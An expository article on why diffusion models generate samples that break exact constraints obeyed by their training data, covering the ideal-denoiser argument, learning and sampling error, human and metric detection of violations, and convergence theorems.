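# Why diffusion models violate constraints that their training data obey

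## What does it mean for a diffusion model to violate a constraint in its training data?

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns from examples to turn random noise into new ones, such as images, videos, fluid flows, molecules or traffic scenes. The training examples often all obey an exact constraint, and the generated samples often violate it. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a model pretrained on celebrity faces and trained it further on 5,050 photographs of hands with five fingers each. Some of its samples were clear pictures of a hand with six fingers. The earlier training on faces cannot fully explain such errors, because a second model, trained only on drawings with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, produced drawings with two pentagons.

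A diffusion model with perfect training and a perfect sampler could not violate a constraint that its training data obey, so violations come from how these models learn and sample.

### How a diffusion model learns and samples

Training begins by damaging the examples on purpose. Take a clean example x_0, which is a long list of numbers such as pixel values, and add Gaussian noise of level t:

x_t = x_0 + t · (standard Gaussian noise).

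At small t the picture looks grainy. Once t is much larger than the spread of the data, nothing recognisable remains. The network, or denoiser, takes the noisy version and the noise level and outputs an estimate D(x_t, t) of the clean example. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error small,

E ||D(x_t, t) − x_0||²,

where the average runs over examples, noise draws and noise levels.

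Many different clean examples could have led to the same x_t, but the denoiser must return a single output. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, so the ideal denoiser returns the average clean sample given the noisy one: D(x, t) = E[x_0 | x_t = x]. This average is usually not a possible example itself. The mean of two images of hands in different poses, for instance, is a blur with no countable fingers. Yeom-Song, Rissanen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations* that the average of several valid solutions to a physical equation does not in general satisfy the equation (linear laws are an exception, because averaging their solutions gives another solution).

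The denoiser also reveals where noisy data are dense. Write p_t for the distribution of the data after noise of level t. Its density is a sum of Gaussian bumps of width t, one around each possible x_0. The log of a single bump has gradient (x_0 − x)/t² at the point x, and averaging over the bumps in proportion to their height at x gives

score(x, t) = gradient of log p_t(x) = (D(x, t) − x)/t².

To generate a sample, one starts from Gaussian noise at a high level T and follows the score downwards. In the convention of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, the path obeys

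dx/dt = (x − D(x, t))/t,

run from t = T to t = 0. A computer does this in steps. The simplest step, from level t to a lower level s, replaces x by (s/t)·x + (1 − s/t)·D(x, t), a weighted average of the current state and the current estimate. A step all the way to s = 0 keeps only the estimate.

To see why the path matters, suppose the data are −1 and +1, equally often. The ideal denoiser is then D(x, t) = tanh(x/t²). At t = 80 it returns almost exactly 0, a value the data never take, for any plausible starting noise. But a path that starts at a positive x and follows the equation exactly stays positive. The denoiser's estimate moves from near 0 towards 1 as t falls, and the path ends at exactly 1. A sampler that uses the same denoiser but jumps from t = 80 to 0 in one step ends near 0, so the error comes entirely from the integration.

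This method is an ODE sampler. Its only randomness is the starting noise, and it usually takes 25 to 100 steps. Ancestral sampling, the older method, adds a little fresh noise at each of about 1,000 steps. With exact scores and infinitely fine steps, the two methods produce the same distribution, a standard result that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) derives.

### Four kinds of constraint

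A constraint is a set C of allowed samples that contains everything the data distribution can produce. A residual r(x) is zero when x lies in C and grows with the size of the violation. *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same definition and notes that the training data hold only allowed examples, so they carry no explicit information about where the allowed region ends. The hand photographs fit the rules "five fingers" and "one of these 5,050 photographs" equally well, and the squared error has no term for either. C is also usually much larger than the data, since it includes samples such as a crude sketch of a five-fingered hand, which satisfies the count but looks nothing like a photograph.

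Equalities are the strictest constraints because they confine the data to a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all possible fields, and almost any random change moves a field off that surface. Most of them come from partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change across space and time. In an incompressible fluid, for instance, the flow into every small region must equal the flow out. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models* (Bastek, Sun and Kochmann, 2024) describes how to check such a law on a generated field. Differences between neighbouring pixels approximate the rates of change, so the equation can be evaluated at every pixel and the boundary conditions along the edge. The results form a vector whose squared length is the residual. *Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data* (2026) reports that generated turbulence violates incompressibility.

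Inequality constraints tolerate more error than equality constraints because many allowed samples lie well inside the boundary, where a small error does not cause a violation. For example, a simulated car must stay on the road and must not overlap the next car. Two discs of radius a do not overlap as long as their centres are at least 2a apart, so max(0, 2a − distance) can serve as a residual.

Discrete rules concern things like counts. Fu and colleagues specify which counts are allowed for each kind of object. A hand must have exactly five fingers. A drawing may have zero or one pentagon but must contain at least one shape, so an empty drawing also breaks the rule. For hands, they also require the image to be clear enough to count the fingers. A clear hand with six fingers is therefore a counting hallucination, while a smear of half-fingers is classed as a different kind of failure. Such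 rules are awkward because pixel values change continuously and counts do not. Morphing a five-fingered hand into a six-fingered one produces an intermediate image with part of a finger.

Other regularities belong only to the distribution as a whole. If a data set contains every rotated copy of a molecule equally often, a large batch of generated molecules can break that rule by favouring some orientations, but no single molecule can. Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, gives an example with points spread evenly around a circle. He computed the exact score, added a constant downward push to it, and started the sampler from noise whose centre he had shifted to the right. The samples still landed on the circle, but they bunched up at the lower right, so their distribution was no longer rotationally symmetric.

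### Why an exact model cannot violate a constraint

The argument takes four steps.

1. The distribution p_0, at zero noise, is the data distribution itself.
2. An exact denoiser gives the exact score of p_t at every noise level, by the formula above.
3. With the exact score, the sampling equation carries a random draw from p_t to a random draw from p_s, for any lower level s. Karras and colleagues treat this as the defining property of the equation.
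4. A draw from p_T, carried exactly down to zero noise, is therefore a draw from p_0. The data fall in C with probability one, so the generated samples do too.

Properties of the whole distribution are also preserved, because the output distribution is identical to the data distribution. Yeom-Song and colleagues call standard diffusion training and sampling unbiased, meaning that with infinite data and the global optimum of the loss, the samples follow the data distribution. The argument also covers thin sets, such as the solutions of an equation, although the end of sampling is delicate there because the score grows without limit as t approaches zero. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey of this thin-set case, reaches the same conclusion for perfectly trained models.

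Randomness alone cannot explain the violations, because the exact process is just as random and never leaves C. It only determines which allowed sample comes out. Some papers nevertheless blame randomness. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) is right that training on allowed examples does not guarantee allowed outputs in practice, but it attributes this to the diffusion process being stochastic. Fu and colleagues found fewer wrong finger counts with ancestral sampling, which injects noise throughout, than with ODE samplers, although ancestral sampling also took many more steps.

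Diffusion models are trained on a finite set of examples because the true data distribution is not available. A denoiser that perfectly minimised the loss on that set would reproduce training examples when used for sampling. Pidstrigach checked this on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 training set. With the exact score for the set, the sampling paths closed in on training images, while with a pretrained network they stopped some distance away. Pure copying would satisfy any constraint on single samples, though it could still break a symmetry, because a finite set of pictures rarely contains all its rotated copies. A model that produces new images has therefore missed the exact optimum of its training loss. To obey the constraint, those images must still lie inside C, which the loss does not specify.

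### Where practice departs from the ideal

If an exact model cannot violate a constraint, every violation must come from at least one source of error. The first possible source is learning error, the difference between the trained denoiser and the ideal one for the true data distribution. It arises because the training data are finite, the network can represent some functions more easily than others, and optimisation stops before reaching the optimum.

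Sampling error covers the rest, and it enters at three places:

- The sampler starts from pure Gaussian noise, whereas p_T still contains a faint trace of the data.
- It takes finite steps, each of them straight, along a path that bends.
- It may stop at a small positive noise level instead of zero, which leaves a remnant of noise or blur.

Starting from the wrong distribution is the least harmful of these errors for individual samples. Pidstrigach proved, under mild conditions, that if the score and the integration are exact, a wrong starting distribution changes how often different samples appear but produces none outside the support of the data. On its own, it can therefore break a symmetry of the distribution or change how often a feature appears, but it can't add an extra finger to a hand.

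*Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound on the total variation distance between the data and the generated samples, which is a sum of three terms. The first comes from the starting distribution and shrinks exponentially as the noising process runs longer. The second comes from using finitely many steps and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The third is the average score error times the square root of the running time, so it grows as the process runs longer.

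Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The data assign probability zero to a sample lying outside C, so the share of the model's samples that violate the constraint cannot exceed the total variation distance between the model and the data. For counts and inequalities, this gives a useful but loose guarantee. For equalities, it is nearly useless. If the sampler stops slightly too early, every sample will typically miss the thin surface where the equality holds. The distance then takes its maximum value of one, and the informative quantity is the size of the residual.

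The inequality also implies only that small errors lead to few violations. Large errors need not lead to many, as the circle shows. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) finds that, for a wide class of models, very small learning errors shift samples along the support of the data, not away from it. Explaining the six-fingered hand therefore requires identifying an error that pushes samples toward violating the constraint, not just showing that the model was imperfect. Giapitzakis and colleagues report that researchers in the field generally believe physically impossible images come from structural biases in the learned score, which would make them more a problem of learning than of sampling.

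### Prompts and flow matching

Disobeying a prompt is different from violating a constraint in the training data. If a user asks for two apples and gets three, the picture may still be typical of the training data. The six-fingered hand is wrong whatever the prompt, and it appears even without one. Users can also add a condition at sampling time that the data never obeyed, such as agreement with particular weather observations. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) distinguishes this added condition from the support of the data. An exact model of the data would correctly produce many samples that don't meet such a condition.

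The distinction is less clear when every training pair of label and sample obeys a strict relation. Christopher and colleagues trained a model of moving objects on labels that encode positions, and its outputs missed the positions they were conditioned on. In such cases the label is part of the data, and the exactness argument applies to the pair. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique, strengthens the label's effect by blending the model's predictions with and without the label. The argument no longer applies under this technique because the blend is generally not the score of the noisy data.

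The same questions apply to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Its network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data, again by regression onto an average, and a numerical solver then follows the field. The samples would match the data distribution if the velocity field and the solver were both exact, but errors in either can produce samples that violate the data's constraints. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) covers the same kinds of cases, including fluid equations with conservation laws.

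## Why can a sample look right and still violate the constraint?

A person looking at a generated picture checks whether anything seems wrong, which is a much weaker test than computing a residual. A sample that violates the constraint can pass this visual check in three different ways.

Some violations are too small to see. An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of brightness per colour, so rounding hides most errors smaller than one level, but an error of that size can still make a sample badly violate an equation that compares neighbouring pixels.

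Some errors are large enough to see, but only measurement reveals that they break a rule. In a sunlit scene, a line from any point on a shadow through the point of the object that casts it must meet all other such lines at a single point. That point is the sun's position in the plane of the picture, and it often lies outside the frame. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror must also meet at one point, and so must the images of parallel edges on a building. Someone with a ruler can check these rules, but few people can do it by eye.

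The remaining violations, such as a broken symmetry, appear only across many samples. Suppose the data contain every drawing and its mirror image equally often, but a model produces the left-facing version 55% of the time. It takes about 400 samples for a 55% share to be two standard errors from 50%, so a person who looks through twenty has no reason to suspect a bias.

### How well people notice wrong lighting

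People can miss inconsistent lighting in a scene, although makers of special effects light every object in a composite scene from the same direction because they assume the audience would notice a mismatch. Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001), in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, showed people displays of 4, 9 or 12 cubes. In half of the displays, the light on one cube came at right angles to the light on the others. When all the cubes faced the same way, people detected the odd one about 90% of the time after only 120 milliseconds. But the odd cube in such a display also differs from the others as a flat pattern, so people can find it without considering the light. When the cubes faced random directions, accuracy averaged 65% at best, and guessing would have given 50%.

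The same team then edited pictures of real scenes so that light directions within them disagreed by 90 degrees on average. People saw 23 pairs, each with one edited and one untouched picture, and knew to look for the one with wrong lighting. They did no better than chance with one second per picture and were right 70% of the time with five seconds. In preliminary tests, other people who were asked only to spot the "doctored" picture stayed at chance even with five seconds.

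Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that the visual system estimates the direction of light locally and does not check whether the estimates agree across the scene. They suggest it had little need to check, because under a single sun the estimates agreed anyway. Painters have long benefited from this. Cavanagh (2005) describes a 1467 painting by Fra Carnevale in which the people in the foreground cast deep shadows and those further back cast none, yet viewers don't find it jarring.

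Large errors are easier to notice than small ones. People easily spot shadows that run in opposite directions, but they do little better than guess when two shadows come from lamps in slightly different places on the same side of a room. The same is true of reflections.

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* reports that diffusion models learn coarse rules, such as that the sun and a shadow lie on opposite sides of an object, but struggle with fine ones, such as how the height of the sun determines the length of the shadow. A viewer could check only the coarse rule by eye, so an image can look right even when its shadow is the wrong length.

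### The photorealism study

For the largest study of how people judge diffusion images, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) put pictures on a public website in 2024 and asked visitors the broader question of whether each one was real or AI-generated. They collected 749,828 responses from 50,444 participants. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from three widely used generators (Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion). The team had generated over 3,000 pictures and kept those that did not look fake at first glance. After a participant's fifth picture, the website randomly set the viewing time to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or left it unlimited.

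The team sorted the visible flaws into five classes:

- **Anatomical implausibilities**, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck.
- **Stylistic artifacts**, such as waxy skin or the look of a film still.
- **Functional implausibilities**, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
- **Violations of physics**, such as shadows that point in different directions or a reflection that doesn't match the face in front of the mirror.
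- **Sociocultural implausibilities**, such as swimwear at a funeral.

Participants correctly labelled 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, after the team set aside the images that more than 90% of participants got right. These figures don't measure how often people notice constraint violations, because a participant can call a picture fake for its waxy skin, which breaks no exact rule, without noticing an incorrect shadow.

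The study contains less evidence about physics than its taxonomy suggests. The team inspected the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of participants had identified, and found violations of physics in only 20, so the accuracy figures by class cover just anatomy, style and function. Those 20 are probably an undercount, because the annotators were also working by eye. Participants, for their part, mostly looked at bodies. According to an automatic labelling of 34,675 comments, 61% mentioned anatomy, 21% function and 15% physics. Among the 218 difficult images, however, functional flaws were the most common, appearing in 59% of them against 51% for anatomical flaws. (The comparison is rough, since the comments were not limited to the difficult images.)

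With more viewing time, accuracy on generated images rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five and 82% at twenty. The share of generated images that fooled most viewers fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty. Unlimited time improved detection of functional flaws the most, probably because they tend to sit away from the main subject. In the experiments of *MIRROR* (2026), lay people also detected generated images more accurately when they could see real ones for reference. People scrolling past a picture usually have neither the time nor the reference images.

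Kamali and colleagues also measured the effect of their own image selection. For 39 of the generated images, they ran the same prompt at least 11 more times and kept every result, which gave 482 unselected images. The selected images were harder to identify as generated than 84% of the unselected ones. Someone who picks the best of a dozen images discards the violations they can see and keeps the ones they miss, so published samples chosen this way make a model seem to obey constraints more often than it does. The study's generators date from 2024 or earlier, so its accuracy figures may not hold for current ones, but this selection effect doesn't depend on the generator.

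### What people catch reliably

People can see at a glance how many objects there are when there are up to about four. Beyond that they have to count, which is slower and less reliable. Six fingers is just past this limit, so noticing the extra one takes a deliberate look.

People rarely miscount the parts of a pictured subject when asked to count them. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired 554 pictures of familiar subjects with versions that had the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People gave the right count for 97.5% of the altered pictures and 98.9% of the normal ones, although each picture appeared for only a few seconds. These figures are somewhat flattering because they use the majority answer of 25 people and the question named the part to count, so they don't show that people would notice a rabbit's extra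 ears unprompted. Still, 84% of participants in the photorealism study identified a picture of three students with malformed fingers without any such hint.

Wrong lighting is also easy to see on a face. In experiments by Ostrovsky and colleagues, people needed about 300 milliseconds to tell normally lit faces from inconsistently lit ones, and nearly twice as long when the faces were upside down. The shadows are the same either way, but people have seen far fewer upside-down faces, so familiarity seems to explain the difference.

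Simple scenes may also make violations easier to spot. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, rendered plain rooms with spheres, boxes and similar shapes, then removed a shadow, lifted an object off the floor or changed a reflection. Human raters scored 96 out of 100 at telling correct scenes from faulty ones and 82 at naming the fault. Only three raters judged the 220 images, and they knew which kinds of fault to expect, so this is weak evidence about casual viewing. Still, it suggests that no fixed limit of human sight makes people miss these violations.

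### What FID measures and what it misses

Researchers rarely inspect samples one by one. They usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. One then computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. With r for real and g for generated,

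FID = ||μ_r − μ_g||² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}).

FID compares only the means and covariances of the real and generated features, so it can be zero even when a relation between features is wrong.

For example, suppose the pictures show a pole in sunlight and the classifier yields just two features. The sun's position is −1 for low on the left, 0 for overhead and +1 for low on the right. The shadow's length is 1 for long and 0 for short. In the data, a low sun always comes with a long shadow and an overhead sun with a short one, so shadow = sun². The model produces each sun position and each shadow length as often as they occur in the data, but pairs them at random.

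| Sun | Shadow | Share of the data | Share of generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | long | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| left | short | 0 | 1/9 |
| overhead | long | 0 | 2/9 |
| overhead | short | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| right | long | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| right | short | 0 | 1/9 |

In both columns the means are 0 and 2/3, the variances are 2/3 and 2/9, and the covariance is 0. FID is therefore zero, apart from sampling noise, even though four out of nine generated pictures are physically impossible. The covariance doesn't reflect the rule because it measures only linear relationships, and here the opposite trends in the left and right halves cancel.

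FID does respond when samples break a linear rule, but only weakly. Suppose that two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, always add up to zero in the data, and that their sum typically misses zero by 0.1 in the generated samples. Almost every sample then breaks the rule, but FID is only about 0.005. Shifting the average of a single feature by 0.07, without breaking any rule, would raise FID by about the same amount.

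In practice, FID uses 2,048 features from Inception, an image classifier. If one of them responded to long shadows under an overhead sun, a model that drew such shadows would shift that feature's mean and raise FID. But Inception learned its features by classifying objects, which puts little pressure on it to develop one like that. The same problem limits FID on violations that appear only across many samples, which a measure computed on large batches should detect well. For example, image classifiers are commonly trained on mirrored copies of their images, which discourages features that distinguish left from right, so FID may barely rise when a model produces too many left-facing drawings.

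*PhyGround* (2026) likewise notes that FVD, the video counterpart of FID, and several other standard video metrics measure similarity or fidelity and were not designed to detect violations of physical laws. Fu and colleagues compared FID with the rate of miscounts and found that FID did not consistently track it. A low FID is still good evidence that a model's images resemble the data overall, which is what FID was designed to measure.

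### Are vision-language models better judges?

If a constraint has a residual, computing it shows whether a sample violates the constraint. But there is no simple formula for checking from a photograph's pixels whether its shadows are right, so researchers have started to use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five, and they counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. The 16 models in *CounterCount* did better a year later, scoring 49.5% on altered pictures and 91.6% on normal ones, but that test was different and had multiple-choice answers. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, they gave the usual count for the subject. They seem to have recognised a rabbit, for example, and answered with the number of ears that rabbits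 have. They gave the usual count much more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one, so a model used as a judge is more likely to pass a four-fingered hand than a six-fingered one.

Those tests mostly ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which could understate what the models can do. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four open models, scores rose by only 3.8 percentage points. Telling the models that some pictures were altered raised scores by an average of 4.3 points across all 16.

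High accuracy can also mislead. In *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025), six vision-language models consistently missed extra fingers and impossible joints, and a specialised detector had the highest accuracy, 76.6% on 3,410 images. But 2,522 of those images contained violations, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 74%. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models more carefully, with follow-up questions about each flaw and clean pictures for comparison. The strongest model flagged 99.37% of the flawed images but answered all four questions about the flaw correctly for only 53.26% of them. The models tended to either miss many real flaws or report flaws in clean pictures.

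Physical plausibility seems no easier to judge. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) compared models with human judgments of 439 videos, and many models did little better than chance when asked only whether a video was physically plausible. Results improved when the questions were about specific physical errors. *OmniPhys* (2026) reports a large gap between the grades that GPT-5.1 and three physics graduate students gave to generated physics diagrams. Part of the gap could be because the students graded physical correctness, while GPT-5.1 graded how well the diagrams followed the instructions.

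Training a model for the job helps, at least on familiar kinds of error. Esfahani and colleagues trained three small open models on their rendered scenes, and one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 64 out of 100 at naming the fault in new scenes. Its score fell to 41 when the researchers produced the same kinds of fault by a different technique, such as pasting in a shadow instead of moving the lamp. The model had partly learned to detect traces of the editing. Diffusion models make mistakes in yet another way, so a judge trained on edited pictures may not work on their images.

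The alternative is to train on human ratings of generated videos. *RoboJudge* (2026), which covers videos of robots handling objects, found that existing judges, including frontier models, agreed poorly with human ratings. A model trained on such ratings agreed best. *PhyGround* released a similar judge for physics in general, but its analysis of the raters gives reason for caution. Raters have limited time and attention, and they must distinguish videos that obey physics from videos that only look plausible. If they miss an inconsistent shadow, a judge trained on their ratings learns to accept it.

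## How small an error is enough to break a constraint?

Any error left at the end of sampling breaks an equality constraint, so it is more useful to measure how far the samples are from satisfying it. Constraints on counts and inequalities tolerate some error. In both cases, though, a close overall match between model and data guarantees little about whether samples satisfy the constraint, even under measures of fit far stricter than FID.

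### What overall fit guarantees

Call the data distribution P and the model's distribution Q. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap in the probability of any event, so it caps the share of samples that violate the constraint:

Q(x lies outside C) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, limits how far the samples lie from C. Imagine pairing generated samples with data samples so that the pairs use up both distributions. W1 is the average distance between partners under the pairing that makes this average smallest. Every data sample lies in C, so a generated sample is at least as close to C as it is to its partner. Averaging over the pairs gives

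E[distance from a generated sample to C] ≤ W1(P, Q).

A model can have a small Wasserstein distance from its data and still produce obvious violations. In a greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a sixth finger might cover 1% of the pixels and change each by 0.5. Erasing it moves the picture by a Euclidean distance of 12.8. If a model is perfect except that it adds such a finger to 1% of its samples, its Wasserstein-1 distance from the data is at most 0.128. Invisible noise of 0.0005 per pixel, about an eighth of one brightness level, also moves every picture by 0.128, but without adding a finger.

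Total variation ranks these two models in the opposite order. It is only 0.01 for the model with extra fingers, but it is 1 for the model with invisible noise if the pictures lie on a thin surface.

The same holds for every equality constraint. C has zero volume, like a line in a plane, so any model with a density is at total variation distance 1 from the data, whether its samples miss C by a billionth or by ten. Beyler and Bach (2025) prefer Wasserstein distances for this reason in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*.

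The Wasserstein bound does limit how many samples lie far from C. The share of samples more than a distance a from C is at most W1/a, so if W1 is 0.001, at most 10% of samples lie more than 0.01 away. If a residual changes by at most K per unit of distance, its average is at most K·W1. K is √2 for the equation x1 + x2 = 1, but it can be very large for residuals that approximate derivatives by comparing neighbouring pixels.

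### A worked example: the line x1 + x2 = 1

Suppose that all the data lie on this line, spread along it in any way. Let u = (x1 + x2 − 1)/√2, the distance from the line, with a sign for the side. The ideal denoiser returns an average of points on the line, which is also on the line. Its estimate therefore has u = 0 at every noise level, however far away the noisy input is. Across the line, the sampling equation becomes

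du/dt = u/t,

so u shrinks in proportion to t. It starts with a spread of about T and reaches exactly zero at t = 0. A sampler that stops at noise level t_min leaves a spread of t_min.

Now give the denoiser a constant bias, so that its estimate always lies at u = δ. The equation becomes du/dt = (u − δ)/t, with the solution

u(t) = δ + (u(T) − δ)·t/T.

At t = 0, every sample lies at distance δ from the line. Ancestral sampling also ends at this distance, because its last step outputs the denoiser's estimate too.

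Taking finite steps does not add to this violation. An Euler step, the simple step from level t to level s described earlier, replaces u by (s/t)·u + (1 − s/t)·δ, which is exactly the solution above, so one step gives the same final u as a thousand. Large steps do cause errors along the line, because the path usually bends in that direction. If half the data sit at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), a single step from t = 80 to zero ends near (½, ½), a point that satisfies the equation but never occurs in the data.

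The Euler step is exact only if the line is straight and the steps are measured in t. Beyler and Bach measure steps in the variance t², where a single Euler step to zero only halves u.

If the bias changes with the noise level, only its value at the lowest level matters, because the sampler's last step outputs the denoiser's estimate at that level. Errors across the line at high noise disappear if the denoiser is correct at the lowest level.

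The remaining error can be hard to detect from the training loss. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the line and the bias is δ = 0.01. At t = 1, the ideal denoiser has an expected squared error of 0.5, and the bias raises it to 0.5001. At t = 0.01, the bias doubles the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, but this barely changes the average over all noise levels. Yet every sample violates the equation. If the samples are otherwise correct, the Wasserstein-1 distance is exactly 0.01, so the Wasserstein bound is tight, while the total variation distance is 1.

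### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In the example the final error is easy to calculate. For general data, convergence theorems bound the distance between P and Q in terms of the errors in learning and sampling. The best-known one, from Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, concerns ancestral sampling and has the three terms described earlier, for the starting noise, the step size h and the score error ε. Their noising process also shrinks the data as it adds noise, which amounts to a change of scale. It runs for a time S, and noise level 80 corresponds to S ≈ 4.4. Up to a constant factor,

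TV(P, Q) ≤ √KL · e^(−S) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)·√S + ε·√S.

The number of coordinates is d, and the other symbols come from the assumptions:

- The true score is Lipschitz with constant L at every noise level, including zero: between two points, it changes by at most L times their distance.
- The data have a finite root-mean-square size m and a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence KL from a standard Gaussian, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.
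- The learned score has a root-mean-square error of at most ε on noisy data at each noise level that the sampler uses.

The step size must also be at most of order 1/L. The theorem does not require the network to be smooth, and it allows the data to form many separate clusters. If the score is accurate enough, taking enough small steps brings the distribution of the samples arbitrarily close to the data distribution.

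Strictly speaking, however, the theorem does not apply to data that obey any hard constraint. If the score is Lipschitz at zero noise, the data have a positive density everywhere, so no region is forbidden. That rules out equality constraints and also simple inequalities, such as the requirement that cars never overlap.

Chen and colleagues handle such data by stopping early and comparing the samples with slightly noised data. Combining the two bounds above then shows that the share of samples farther than a from C is at most the total variation distance between the samples and the noised data, plus the Wasserstein distance between the noised data and the clean data divided by a. This guarantee can require many steps. The number grows with the eighth power of the inverse Wasserstein tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the steps by 256. Lee, Lu and Tan (2023), in *Convergence of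 score-based generative modeling for general data distributions*, similarly obtain Wasserstein guarantees for any bounded data, but total variation guarantees only with extra smoothness.

Counts are more robust in principle, since slight noise doesn't change the number of fingers in a picture, but guaranteeing them requires extreme accuracy. For fewer than 1% miscounts in 256 × 256 greyscale pictures, ε·√S must be below about 0.01, so ε must be below about 0.005. At high noise the score has a length of about √65,536 = 256, so the network would need a relative accuracy of roughly one part in 50,000, ignoring the constant factor. A much less accurate network might still count correctly, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition and treats every kind of score error as potentially harmful.

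Wasserstein theorems apply directly to data on thin surfaces. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis (2024), in *Score-based generative models are provably robust*, bound W1 for a sampler with infinitely fine steps, on a box whose opposite sides join up. Apart from a term for the starting noise, the bound is a constant times

(1 + √G)·E,

where G is the steepest slope of the learned score and E is the square root of the squared score error added up over the sampling time. Stopping early adds a term proportional to t_min, and a finite training set adds another. By the inequality above, the result also bounds the average distance to C.

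This guarantee becomes very loose near a thin surface, because the score is steep there. In the linear example with δ = t_min = 0.01, √G is 100 and E is about 0.7. Their product is about 70, but the samples lie about 0.01 from the line.

The early-stopping term also usually overestimates how far samples are from the constraint. Beyler and Bach bound it by √d·t_min, and *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) has a term of the same form. This bound includes the leftover noise in all d directions. If the constraint is a single linear equation on 65,536 pixels, only the noise in one direction moves the sample off it. The bound is then 256·t_min, but the average distance from the constraint is about 0.8·t_min.

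Beyler and Bach prove a bound on the Wasserstein-2 (W2) distance for the ODE sampler with Euler steps. W2 uses root-mean-square distances and is never smaller than W1. The bound multiplies the learning error by exp(R²/(2·t_min²)), where R is the distance from the origin to the farthest data point. With R = 1 and t_min = 0.1, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

Much of this factor may have nothing to do with constraints. It allows for cases where the sampler sits between two data points and a tiny change decides which one it reaches. Ending at the wrong data point increases the Wasserstein distance, but both points satisfy the constraint. In *Error Estimates of a Training-Free Diffusion Model for High-Dimensional Sampling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) eliminated learning error by using the exact score of a Gaussian mixture. The error of Euler steps then fell in proportion to the step size.

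Even when the average score error is small, some samples can be badly wrong. Beyler and Bach show this by adding the term α‖x‖x to the exact score. A small enough α makes the mean-square score error as small as desired, but some paths of the ODE still diverge to infinity before sampling ends. They therefore assume that the learned score is about as smooth as the true one, and stress that the training objective does not enforce this.

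### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The general theorems treat all directions of error alike, but an equality depends only on errors that move a sample off the surface. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, separate these from errors along the surface. For data on a smooth surface and small t, they show that near the surface

log p_t(x) ≈ −dist(x)²/(2t²) + log-density of the data at the nearest point + a curvature term,

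apart from a term that does not depend on x. The first part produces a pull towards the surface of size dist(x)/t², which dominates the score as t falls. The other parts stay bounded. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, derive the same split and point out that the ideal denoiser at low noise is close to a projection onto the surface, with a difference of order t².

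Li and colleagues deduce how accurate the score must be as t approaches zero. Dividing a denoiser error by t² gives the score error, so one can restate their result for the denoiser:

| Denoiser error as t falls to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| Shrinks faster than t² | Samples follow the data distribution |
| Shrinks in proportion to t² | Samples approach the surface, but their distribution on it can be wrong |
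| Shrinks to zero, however slowly | Samples approach the surface |
| Stays at a constant δ | No guarantee |

Satisfying an equality is thus much easier than reproducing the distribution, including any symmetry it has. A constant bias falls just outside the guarantee, and in the linear example it causes a violation of size δ. The result is limited because it concerns the largest error anywhere in a region around the surface, whereas training controls the average error. It also starts from the score of the sampler's final distribution, so it does not describe how errors build up during sampling.

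Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, follow the sampling process and prove that it tolerates large errors in the score. For ancestral sampling with infinitely fine steps, samples reach the surface from any starting point even if the score is wrong by almost 50% everywhere. With finite steps that shrink by a fixed ratio, samples approach the surface for any relative error below 100%, and their distance to it falls exponentially with the number of steps.

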